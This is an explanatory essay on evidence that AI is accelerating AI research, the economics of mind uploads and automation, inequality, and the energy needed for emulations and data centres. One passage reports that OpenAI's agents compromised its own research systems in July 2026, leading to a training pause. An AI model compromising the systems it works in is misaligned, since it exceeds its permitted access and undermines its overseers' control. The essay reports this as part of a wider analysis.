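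An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up AI research. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call such acceleration the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They also warn that forecasting methods are immature and that experts often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

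The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR attributed most of the increase to AI's own work and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for AI improving AI.)

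Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, redraws the chart that METR was able to publish. It suggests that the chart fits a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which is still some acceleration.

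A small experiment supports the claim that newer AI makes researchers more productive. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the difference came from better researchers choosing the better model, but the pilot tested only one task, which had a clear score.

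Another sign of acceleration is that OpenAI's models, tested before any specialised training, have been improving faster at predicting a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines 13 models released since 2022. The standard measure of prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Larger training runs or better ideas could have caused the faster decline.

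Money could also explain some of the acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated in spring 2026 that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was by then growing eightfold a year. Companies can spend this revenue on more computers and staff, which would speed up progress even if AI did no research. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company points out that its computing power had also grown.

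### Fast, accelerating or runaway

In a runaway loop, the time AI takes to double in quality keeps falling because each improvement speeds up the next. Progress can be fast, or even accelerate, without such a loop. If AI doubled in quality every four months for ten years, it would improve quickly but at a constant rate. If the doubling time fell from twelve months to six and stayed there, progress would have accelerated only once.

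| Pattern | Example of doubling times | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 4, 4, 4, 4 months | Strong: time horizons, results in mathematics, OpenAI's research tasks |
| Accelerating progress | 12, 6, 6, 6 months | Good, though the size and cause are uncertain: METR's study of Anthropic, OpenAI's prediction errors |
| Runaway loop | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 months | Not yet shown |

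The acceleration so far doesn't prove that there is a runaway loop, because handing research over to AI speeds it up whatever the value of r. Suppose a company's staff do ten units of research a month and AI starts doing another ten. Progress roughly doubles in speed at first. It then keeps accelerating as the AI takes over and improves if r is above 1, but eventually slows down again if r is below 1. The two cases can look much the same during the handover. At OpenAI the handover is far from complete: in the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks there needed at least one human intervention.

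Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar conclusion by dividing the loop into three stages. Better AI has to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to produce more total research effort, and the effort has to produce better AI. He thinks the recent evidence strengthens the case for the first stage greatly, the second less, and the third only a little. For the second stage, a twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour nearly useless, but that shortage could still become serious later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, which need more chips.

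Davidson is much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research than that an intelligence explosion will follow, which he says "still could go either way". He says automation would probably make progress two to three times faster even without a runaway loop, and he doubts that society could handle that. A company could test for the loop by checking whether doubling times kept shrinking after AI had taken over the research, with computing power held roughly constant. No company has yet been able to run this test.

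Altman and Musk have nevertheless said that the singularity has arrived. In August 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that AI met none of the usual definitions. People can still switch AI off, they have not merged with it, and it does not surpass them at everything. Good's ultraintelligent machine would have to surpass people at every intellectual activity, including the kinds of judgment at which METR still finds AI weak.

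### How much depends on the rest of society

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) accepts that advanced AI could transform society and takes seriously the prospect of AI improving AI. But it argues that the pace of this transformation will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology improves. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic program still has to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The paper rejects the view, which it attributes to many heads of AI companies, that superintelligence would simply remove such obstacles.

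Their argument is mainly about AI's effects, so it could be right even if a runaway loop began tomorrow. But if Reed is also right, slow adoption would slow AI development too, because developers would have to wait for the experience their models need. AI companies are the most likely exception to slow adoption. The median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. By mid-August that researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and by the November report $2,400 worth. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. These researchers build AI for a living, so their habits are little guide to how quickly hospitals will adopt it, but a loop confined to AI research would only require AI researchers to change how they work.

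People could also decide to interrupt the loop, which Chalmers counted among the things that might prevent superintelligence. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research systems, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on its Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the following week, but increased use by other models offset about 85 percent of the drop.

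## Who would gain in an economy of machine minds

*The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), assumes that brain emulation becomes cheap and applies ordinary economics to the result. Hanson agrees with the optimists that an economy could produce far more than any has so far if engineers could copy skilled workers as easily as software. But he expects most of the copied minds, which he calls "ems" (short for emulations), to earn little more than the cost of the computers they run on, while people with living bodies get by on what they own.

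### How copying pushes wages down

Suppose an accountant earns $80,000 a year, and an upload with the same skills costs $10,000 a year to run. A company could make a copy, charge clients $70,000 for its work and keep most of the money. Rivals could make their own copies and charge less, and adding copies would stay profitable until the wage had fallen close to $10,000. The human accountant would have to accept about that much for the same work, although few people in a rich country could live on it.

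The cost of training hardly changes the result. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus each copy's share of the training cost, plus whatever extra it took to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If training one accountant costs $200,000 and a thousand copies share that cost, each copy's share is $200. The book puts almost all wages within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, or up to $40,000 in this example. Hanson accepts that a minimum wage could keep pay higher, but uploads can be transmitted as signals, so employers could run their copies in a country without one.

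Wages fall this far only if some uploads will work for so little. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines a contract lawyer who has uploaded. She agrees to be copied if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, and a lender pays for the copy's new brain and body in return for part of its wages. Other lawyers may refuse, but copies of those who agree soon fill the market. Hanson compares this to Darwinian evolution, though it would be much faster because a copy inherits its original's values almost exactly and can start work at once.

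The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this selection would go further than Hanson allows. In Hanson's book, ems fall in love, practise religions and tell stories, because people do. Writing for Econlib (2016), Caplan asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". If he is right, much of the book's social detail is wrong, but its prediction about wages becomes more likely.

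Hanson does not think the ems would be miserable. They need not feel hunger or pain, and they would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds. But they might work twelve hours a day, and most would be temporary copies that end after a short task. Hanson expects them to see ending as like forgetting an afternoon, though someone who thinks each copy is a separate person would count it as a death. The ems' contentment would be poor evidence for his view, because employers would have chosen minds that accept the arrangement.

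Biological humans would earn no wages, but Hanson expects their total wealth to rise fast even as their share of the world's wealth falls. He thinks the economy might double in less than a month. If someone's $100,000 of shares kept pace through ten doublings, they would be worth about $102 million, but a person with no assets would gain nothing from this growth. Caplan agrees, in an exchange on Econlib, that wages would fall to subsistence while people lived well on land, capital and robots. In his review of Hanson's book, also on Econlib, he complains that Hanson neglects the welfare of biological humans, the group Hanson's readers care about.

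Hanson also assumed that when uploads arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability. AI now looks likely to reach human ability before uploads arrive, which makes the outlook for uploads worse. If an AI system could do the accountant's work for $1,000 a year, the wage would fall towards $1,000, and an upload that cost $10,000 a year to run could not support itself. People who upload to keep up with the machines might therefore need savings to live on.

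### Why wages might not fall

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from a similar idea but reaches a less alarming conclusion about pay. He assumes that AI can eventually do every job, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Suppose the computers needed to replace a nurse could otherwise produce $60,000 worth of goods a year. Employing the nurse frees those computers for other work, so the nurse's work is worth $60,000 a year.

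In the simplest version of his model, where AI ends up doing some of every kind of work, the economy's output is

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the available computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit. Workers receive H ÷ (Q + H) of all income. If Q equals H, they get half. If Q then grows to 99 times H, output rises fiftyfold and the workers' share drops to 1 percent, but their wages stay the same.

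Restrepo also separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as live performance. Growth can't continue indefinitely without more bottleneck work, so AI eventually does every kind of it, though people may still do some too. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because replacing them isn't worth the computing power. Their pay therefore stays below what replacing them would cost.

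In both Hanson's and Restrepo's models, wages can't exceed the cost of a machine that could do the same job, but the models differ on what happens to that cost. In Hanson's early paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers keep getting cheaper and investors keep building more of them. Other inputs don't grow as fast, so each new machine adds less than the last and the value of its work falls. Restrepo assumes that nothing is scarce except computing power and labour. Doubling both doubles output, so a unit of computing power keeps its value however many there are. He also assumes that programmers eventually stop finding ways to do a person's job with less computing.

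| | Hanson | Restrepo |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacing a worker | Keeps falling with the price of computers | Settles at a fixed level |
| Effect of adding more machines | Each adds less than the last | Each adds as much as the last in the long run |
| Wages | Fall towards the cost of hardware | Total at least as high as before AI |
| Labour's share of income | Rises, if uploads count as workers | Shrinks towards zero |

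The disagreement in the last row is partly about how income is classified. An upload that earns $10,200 and pays $10,000 to rent its hardware adds $10,200 to the world's wages, but the owner of the hardware gets nearly all of it. If the company ran an AI system on its own computers instead, the same money would count as income from capital, and it would still go to the owner of the computers.

Restrepo argues that AI can't make workers as a group poorer, because they could always set up a zone without AI and carry on as before. But such a zone would need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid it for both. Restrepo admits that the argument fails if other resources are scarce, though he expects AI to increase the supply of many of them. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes it as highly plausible that limited land and energy will eventually push human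 wages below what people need to live.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, that he compares full automation with no automation. Workers today are somewhere in between, and wages have tended to fall in jobs where machines took over the most expert part. His result also concerns the total wage bill, so some workers could lose a great deal while others gain. Restrepo expects the losses to be sudden if computing power is plentiful, because companies will then automate each task as soon as AI can do it. A worker who moves from one task to the next as AI takes them over can keep a high wage until the last task is automated, but the wage then drops at once to the cost of the computers that can do the work.

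If people remained essential to even one important kind of work, they could do much better. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour survives in Restrepo's model if some essential physical task cannot be automated with any amount of computing power. Trammell and Patel point out in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that demand for labour would then soar and workers' share of income might even rise. For example, if robots could do everything except plumbing, plumbers would be rich, at least until enough people retrained to bring down the price of plumbing.

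### Whether growth would explode

The economic case for explosive growth is that investors can build more machines but can't build more people. Hanson's early paper shows how much this could matter. He assumes that general technology improves by 1 percent a year, that the human population grows by 1.5 percent, and that the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous rate of about 34.7 percent a year. With people doing the work, annual growth is

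(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ 0.48 ≈ 4.3 percent.

The weights 0.25 and 0.02 reflect the importance of labour and computers in production. Dividing by 0.48 allows for the extra machines and buildings that growth pays for, which bring more growth. When computers can replace workers, the weight on labour moves to computers, and growth becomes

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ 0.23 ≈ 45 percent.

Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If customers still insisted on human workers for some services, so that labour kept a weight of 0.05, output would double every 27 months and human wages would rise with it. A modest preference for human waiters, nurses or musicians could therefore slow growth somewhat but make ordinary workers much better off.

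The forecast depends heavily on the price of computers. Thompson and colleagues report that quality-adjusted prices for ordinary processors fell by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. At that rate, the same formula gives growth of about 14 percent. The graphics chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to reach the same limits.

Restrepo's model has no explosion. Output grows as fast as computing power, or faster if AI also does science. If computing power grew by 20 percent a year and ideas became harder to find at a moderate rate (a value of 2 for the term he calls β), output would grow by

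20 × (1 + ½) = 30 percent.

That is very fast by any historical standard, but the rate doesn't keep rising unless computing power itself explodes.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015, published in a journal in 2021), Nordhaus searched economic data for signs that growth was about to explode. He reasoned that this depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If the substitution is easy, productivity growth should accelerate and capital's share of income should approach 100 percent. But productivity growth was slowing. According to the forum post *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, he concluded from six such tests that there would be no singularity before 2100.

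Those tests are weak evidence about AI systems that did not exist when he ran them. Capital's share has since risen, which is the change he was looking for. Trammell and Patel put it as high as 44 percent in most of American business, above the usual range of 20 to 40 percent in rich countries but still far below 100 percent. It has risen less in the economy as a whole.

"Weak links", tasks that hold back everything else, play a larger role in newer models. Suppose companies spend 2 percent of the economy's resources on software, and extra software can't replace anything else they need. If software became free and unlimited, they could move that 2 percent to other uses, and the economy would be about 2 percent richer. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth won't speed up until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that weak links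 could make the dangers of AI arrive sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one of them.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, used American data to estimate how much automation has contributed to past growth. They found that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by shifting work to machines, which improve faster. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Jones and Tonetti project that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

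In their fastest scenario, every automated task improves as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. At that rate, output would double in less than six years. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 percent, mainly because it predicts earlier automation. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, described in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. These economists and their critics largely agree that weak links matter but disagree about how fast AI will remove them, which past data can't settle.

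Companies may also leave people in jobs that machines could already do. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision can perform, such as visual inspection. The study estimated that people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. A small bakery, for example, may not save enough of a baker's time to pay for a system that checks the ingredients. The system could become worth buying if one company could adapt the same software cheaply for thousands of bakeries.

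### Kurzweil's economic forecasts

Hanson's early paper mentions a projection from past growth that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years, with a median date of about 2025. He stressed how uncertain the projection was, and the faster growth didn't happen.

*Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, examines Kurzweil's economic forecasts. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year, and that the underlying rate would keep accelerating. Between 2002 and 2024, growth passed 3.5 percent only in 2004, when a housing bubble was starting, and in 2021, when the country was recovering from the pandemic. He also wrongly expected recessions to be shallow and short. The deepest since the 1930s began a few years later. His 2005 book gives no growth forecast of his own.

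The economist Arnold Kling worked out what Kurzweil's ideas would mean for the American government's debts. He argued that the country could easily afford its pensions and health care if output per person in 2025 was more than five times its level when he wrote. That would have taken growth of about 8.4 percent a year for twenty years. FAI puts output per person at about $44,000 in 2005 and $70,000 now, a rise of 59 percent. If the second figure is in more recent dollars, as seems likely, the real increase was smaller.

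Kurzweil replies that the statistics miss most of the gains. The computer he used as a student cost $3.1 million in 1963, and a far more powerful phone now adds only a few hundred dollars to measured output. He values the time Americans spent on Facebook in 2020 at $287 billion by pricing it at the minimum wage. People do get things they value for free, but his estimate is generous, since many would not pay the minimum wage for another hour on Facebook. People also can't pay rent with free services, and a government can't easily tax those services to support people who have lost their jobs.

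Musk has made a bolder forecast, which FAI quoted in January 2026, of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and possibly triple-digit growth within about five years. Quarterly growth had mostly been above 3.5 percent since Trump returned to office, but FAI estimates from a statistical model that even 5 percent would be within the normal range. A quarter at an annual rate of 10 percent would be very hard to explain as normal variation, unless the economy was recovering from a crisis. FAI expects the typical American's income to improve only modestly by 2035.

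### Who would own the machines

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. An extra hammer is worth little without another hand to use it, so when the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were, so this correction would end and inequality would tend to keep growing, as Piketty argued.

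Ownership is already very unequal. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, or owe more than they own. The richest 1 percent of households hold 54 percent of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half hold 1 percent. An average household in the top group therefore has 2,700 times as many shares as an average household in the bottom half. Real estate, typically the family home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy. Many of the fastest-growing companies are private, so only their staff and large investors can buy in.

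Poor countries could lose their main way of catching up. They have grown quickly by combining imported machines with local workers, but that advantage disappears when the machines need no workers. Owning natural resources would help some of them, though only about 5 percent of the world's income currently goes to resource owners.

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme. Governments would no longer have to worry that high taxes discouraged hard work, but investors could move their money abroad. If capital earned 5 percent a year, shifting new investment to a low-tax country would give that country twice as much capital as its neighbour in around a decade. At 100 percent a year, it would take one year. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, notes that Trammell and Patel's essay combines many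 separate questions, including how quickly equipment wears out and who really pays a tax.

Ending poverty would take much less redistribution than ending inequality. Suppose a country raised 5 percent of national income by taxing only land and other natural resources. If the economy had grown a hundredfold, the tax would raise five times the country's entire income today, enough to make everyone rich by present standards. If the economy had only doubled, the tax would raise a tenth of today's income, which is not enough to live on. A government that expects explosive growth could promise a great deal with a small tax, but it would need a much larger one if growth turned out as Jones and Tonetti project.

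Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource whose returns everyone shares. Both depend on people keeping political power after the economy stops needing their work. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI companies could become too powerful for people to keep it. Trammell and Patel reply that people who can't stop production may still be able to cause enough destruction to demand a say. One commenter on their essay is unconvinced because biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. The commenter also expects AI systems to end up owning most of the capital.

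### What would stay scarce

Robots can build more houses, but a particular beach only has room for so many. If a hundred families fill it and everyone's income triples, it still holds only a hundred families, and the price of a house there can triple too. Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to bid up the most beautiful places while ordinary homes lose value. Uploads might care less about this scarcity, since a virtual beach can have as many houses as anyone wants.

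Status is harder to multiply, because only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth, even in a virtual world. Hanson expects ems to form classes based on how fast they run, with faster ems ranking higher. Cheaper computers would let everyone run faster without changing anyone's rank.

Some things are valuable because a person does them. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which depends on human struggle. Attention is also limited. Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, starts from Herbert Simon's remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" and argues that cheap AI writing will make it harder to tell who knows what they are talking about, so reliable evidence of competence will become scarce. Even if material abundance meant that nobody went hungry, people would still have plenty to compete for, and those who owned the most would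 usually win.

### Who would own an upload's hardware

An upload that owned enough capital could pay for the computer it runs on without working. At a return of 5 percent a year, it would need $200,000 to cover running costs of $10,000 a year. Hanson expects the cost to be roughly proportional to speed, so an upload that ran at a tenth of the normal speed would need only $20,000. To that upload, a year in the outside world would seem to last about five weeks. Hanson thinks many uploads would retire this way, although a slow mind would be vulnerable to wars and collapses that seemed to arrive very quickly.

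Most of Hanson's ems would have to pay rent or repay the loan that funded their creation. In his 1994 essay, a copy that runs out of money faces "eviction" from its brain and body. Unlike a tenant who loses a flat, an evicted upload can't look for another home, because it can't do anything until someone runs it again. It could bargain with its landlord only if it had the right to move its file to another company's computers and the file would run there. Someone considering uploading would therefore need to know who could read, copy or delete the file, as well as what the service cost.

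The law might also treat the upload itself as property. Hanson accepts that uploads could be enslaved, but argues that low wages would leave little profit in owning them. Small profits could still add up across many copies. If a free upload earned $10,500 a year and cost $10,000 a year to run, an owner who kept the wages of a million copies could make $500 million annually. A thief could start with a single stolen file, which is why Hanson expects uploads to be obsessed with security. In 1994 he warned against treating uploads as property or banishing them from ordinary society, because people rarely revolt against neighbours they live and trade with.

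Hanson also opposed delaying mind uploading, because hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime and the first few dozen uploads could then copy themselves into almost every job before anyone else had a chance. He preferred a tax on uploads to a ban, with the money going to people who had lost their wages. But he noted that if each copy counts as a person, such a tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

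## The energy and materials that uploads and abundance would need

Digital life could be better or worse for the environment than life in a body, depending mainly on how much electricity an upload would use. Abundance for people who keep their bodies would also affect the environment, since robots and data centres need energy.

### The power to run one mind

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but the average American uses energy at a rate of about 10 kilowatts, counting transport, heating, industry and everything else. The world average is a little over 2 kilowatts. An upload that ran on less than 10 kilowatts, and used no energy for anything else, would therefore use less than the average American.

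Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that modelling one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second. If human neurons took the same, a whole brain would need between

86 billion × 0.3 million ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁶ and 86 billion × 4 million ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

A current AI chip can do roughly 2.5 trillion operations per joule, and a watt is one joule per second, so the emulation would draw about 10 to 140 kilowatts. That is as much energy as one to fourteen Americans use.

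Both figures are probably too low. Human neurons are larger than a mouse's, and simulating synapses takes most of the computing. Schons's estimate for the simplest human brain model, 10¹⁹ operations a second, implies 4 megawatts at 2.5 trillion operations per joule. But chips reach that efficiency only on the orderly arithmetic that AI uses, and they draw power while they wait for data. The simulation by Lu and colleagues ran 120 times slower than a real brain on 14,000 chips. If each chip drew 300 watts, one second of simulated activity took about 500 million joules, so running at normal speed with the same efficiency would take 500 megawatts.

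More detailed models would need much more, as the computing estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap show.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Power with current chips | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 400 watts | 20 living brains |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ | 400 kilowatts | 40 Americans' energy use |
| Voltages and ion channels | 10²² | 4 gigawatts | Four large nuclear reactors |
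| The same, plus neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | 10²⁵ | 4 terawatts | A fifth of the world's energy use |
| The same, plus proteins | 10²⁶ | 40 terawatts | Twice the world's energy use |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 4 × 10³⁰ watts | Ten thousand suns |

Simulating a virtual world would take far less power than running the mind that lives in it. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a simulated body would need around a hundred trillion operations a second, and convincing surroundings for all the senses several hundred trillion. With current chips, that comes to a few hundred watts, less than an electric kettle uses. Running the mind a thousand times faster, as Moravec imagined, would take a thousand times as much power.

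### How far better hardware could reduce it

The brain runs on 20 watts, which shows that a physical system can support a mind on that much power. If its activity is equivalent to 10¹⁸ operations a second, it performs about 20,000 times as many operations per joule as a current chip.

Part of that gap exists because an ordinary simulation updates every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times a second, although a typical human neuron fires only a few times a second at rest. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that event-driven programs, which calculate only when a signal arrives, could cut the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude. The savings shrink when many densely connected neurons fire often.

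Intel's Hala Point, a machine built for event-driven models, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take about 75 of these machines, drawing up to 195 kilowatts. Matching the 164 trillion synapses of the cortex would take about 1,280 machines, drawing up to 3.3 megawatts. Such specialised hardware would therefore not yet make an upload cheap to run.

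Physics also limits how efficient conventional computers can become. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a result known as Landauer's principle. If each operation erases a thousand bits, the best possible chip would be about 140,000 times as efficient as today's, and the 4-gigawatt emulation would need about 29 kilowatts. The 4-terawatt emulation would still need 29 megawatts. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle use less energy, but nobody has built one that could run anything close to a brain emulation.

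### Land and water for eight billion uploads

If eight billion people uploaded and each upload drew 10 kilowatts, together they would use 80 terawatts, more than four times the world's current energy use. But they would free up a lot of land, because uploads don't need food. Farming takes about 48 million square kilometres, or 6,000 square metres per person. If solar farms average 10 watts per square metre of ground, each upload would need only 1,000 square metres of them.

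An upload that used 60 kilowatts would need a solar farm as large as the farmland it replaced, and one that used more would take up more land than it freed. At 140 kilowatts each, eight billion uploads would need solar farms covering about three-quarters of the earth's land. Nuclear power would take much less space. It is therefore reasonable to hope that uploading would let forests spread if emulations become very efficient, but that hope would be badly wrong if each one needed megawatts.

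The amount of water uploads would use depends on how operators cool the computers. Many data centres cool them by evaporating water, and the heat from one kilowatt-hour of electricity can evaporate about 1.5 litres. A 10-kilowatt upload cooled entirely this way would use about 360 litres a day, slightly more than an American uses at home. Growing a person's food takes thousands of litres a day, though much of that is rain that would have fallen on the land anyway. Closed cooling systems save water but often use more electricity. Location matters more than the total, because a data centre in a dry region may compete with farms and households for water.

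### What data centres use now

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and that in 2030 they will use 950, about 3 percent of the world's total. In November 2026 the agency warned that demand could double by 2030 and strain grids, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

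The 2030 figure is an average of 108 gigawatts, enough to run about 11 million uploads at 10 kilowatts each, or 27,000 at 4 megawatts, if the world's data centres ran nothing else. Mass uploading would need either much better hardware or an electricity system many times larger than the one now under construction.

Three percent is a small share of the world's electricity, but the demand is concentrated in a few places. The IEA expects data centres to account for almost half of the growth in American electricity demand by 2030. The largest data centre under construction could use as much electricity as two million households. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in Britain could together require 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand. Developers may never build many of these, but grid companies still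 have to plan for them.

Electricity supply also expands more slowly than computing. A company can have a data centre running in two to three years, but power lines and power stations usually take longer, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced chip packaging. Because of these shortages, the agency has barely changed its 2030 forecast since 2025, despite the surge in spending on AI.

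Advocates of abundance rightly reply that AI is becoming more efficient. The trade publication Enlit reports that energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than the year before, because efficiency made AI cheaper and people used much more of it. If people had kept to the same kinds of task, the number of tasks would have risen about fifteenfold, but they also moved on to more demanding uses, such as agents.

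AI could also save energy elsewhere, for example by balancing grids or finding better materials, but Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that this is happening slowly. An AI system needs data about a grid to improve it, and only 10 percent of the world's electricity consumption is covered by policies that make electricity data open.

### Materials for a billion robots

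Altman's billion robots would not need much metal. At 60 kilograms each, they would weigh 60 million tonnes, and the world makes nearly two billion tonnes of steel a year. Some components would be a bigger problem, such as the rare-earth magnets in the robots' motors. If each robot had 2 kilograms of these magnets, a billion robots would need 2 million tonnes, about eight years of world production at roughly a quarter of a million tonnes a year. Manufacturers would have to open new mines and refineries or design motors that use other magnets, and either could take years. If each robot drew 500 watts on average, running them all would take nine times as much electricity as data centres used in 2025.

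People can recycle minerals, unlike fuel. They can also mine poorer ores if they have enough energy, although that means digging up more rock and leaving more waste. A shortage of copper or rare earths is therefore more likely to delay abundance than to prevent it, provided energy is plentiful and people accept the damage from mining.

### Thirteen doublings

Energy use can't keep growing forever, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy works out what would happen if energy use kept growing at 2.3 percent a year, close to its rate over the past century. At that rate, it would double every 30 years and increase tenfold every century.

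People now use about 18 terawatts. The earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, so the number of doublings between the two is

log₂(122,000 ÷ 18) ≈ 12.7.

Thirteen doublings at Murphy's rate take a little under 400 years. By his formula, the earth's average surface temperature would then be above 60°C, and one more doubling would bring it close to the boiling point of water. Fusion or any other source that adds heat would have the same effect, even if it emitted no greenhouse gases.

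Murphy doesn't expect this to happen. He uses the calculation to show that growth in energy use must stop, and thinks it will probably stop much sooner, perhaps within decades, as fossil fuels run down and ecosystems degrade. The calculation doesn't support that timing, which depends on politics, technology and how much damage people will tolerate.

Ending poverty would take far fewer than thirteen doublings. If all eight billion people used energy at the American rate, they would use 80 terawatts, just over two doublings from today. Supplying that much energy would be a huge undertaking, and disastrous for the climate if it came from fossil fuels, but the waste heat would be small. The heat limit rules out endless growth but leaves plenty of room for everyone to be rich by today's standards.

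### Growth without more energy

Economists often reply that output can grow while energy use stays flat. Malani's *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* describes a long dispute between natural scientists, who tend to stress finite resources, and economists, who stress productivity and substitution. The two sides agree more than they seem to, since even the blog post *Murphy's law*, which makes fun of how Murphy portrays economists, accepts that energy use can't grow exponentially forever.

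The world gets about 1 percent more output from each unit of energy every year. Murphy thinks much of this comes from improvements that will run out. Electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient, and LED lights are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. Some rich countries also look more efficient than they are because they import goods that other countries used energy to make.

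If the supply of energy and materials stopped growing when they made up half the economy, and the economy still grew tenfold every century, their share would fall to 5 percent after a hundred years and 0.5 percent after two hundred. Food and fuel would be almost free, although everyone needed them and nobody could produce more. Murphy finds this absurd, because one rich person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. He reasons that if the share could never fall below a quarter, output could only double before it levelled off.

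That last step confuses what people spend with what they get. Suppose people always spend a quarter of their income on physical goods in fixed supply, and the rest on medicine, music and software that improve by 3 percent a year. Statisticians would record growth of about

0.75 × 3 = 2.25 percent a year,

even though physical goods kept their share of spending. Nobody knows whether quality can keep improving for centuries, but a fixed supply of energy doesn't rule it out. Murphy himself accepts that innovation could continue after physical growth ended, so part of the dispute is about what to call growth.

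Some promises of abundance would need more energy than others. Better medicine may need little extra, but a billion robots building houses and chip factories would need a lot. So would a growing population of uploads, because every thought they had would use electricity.

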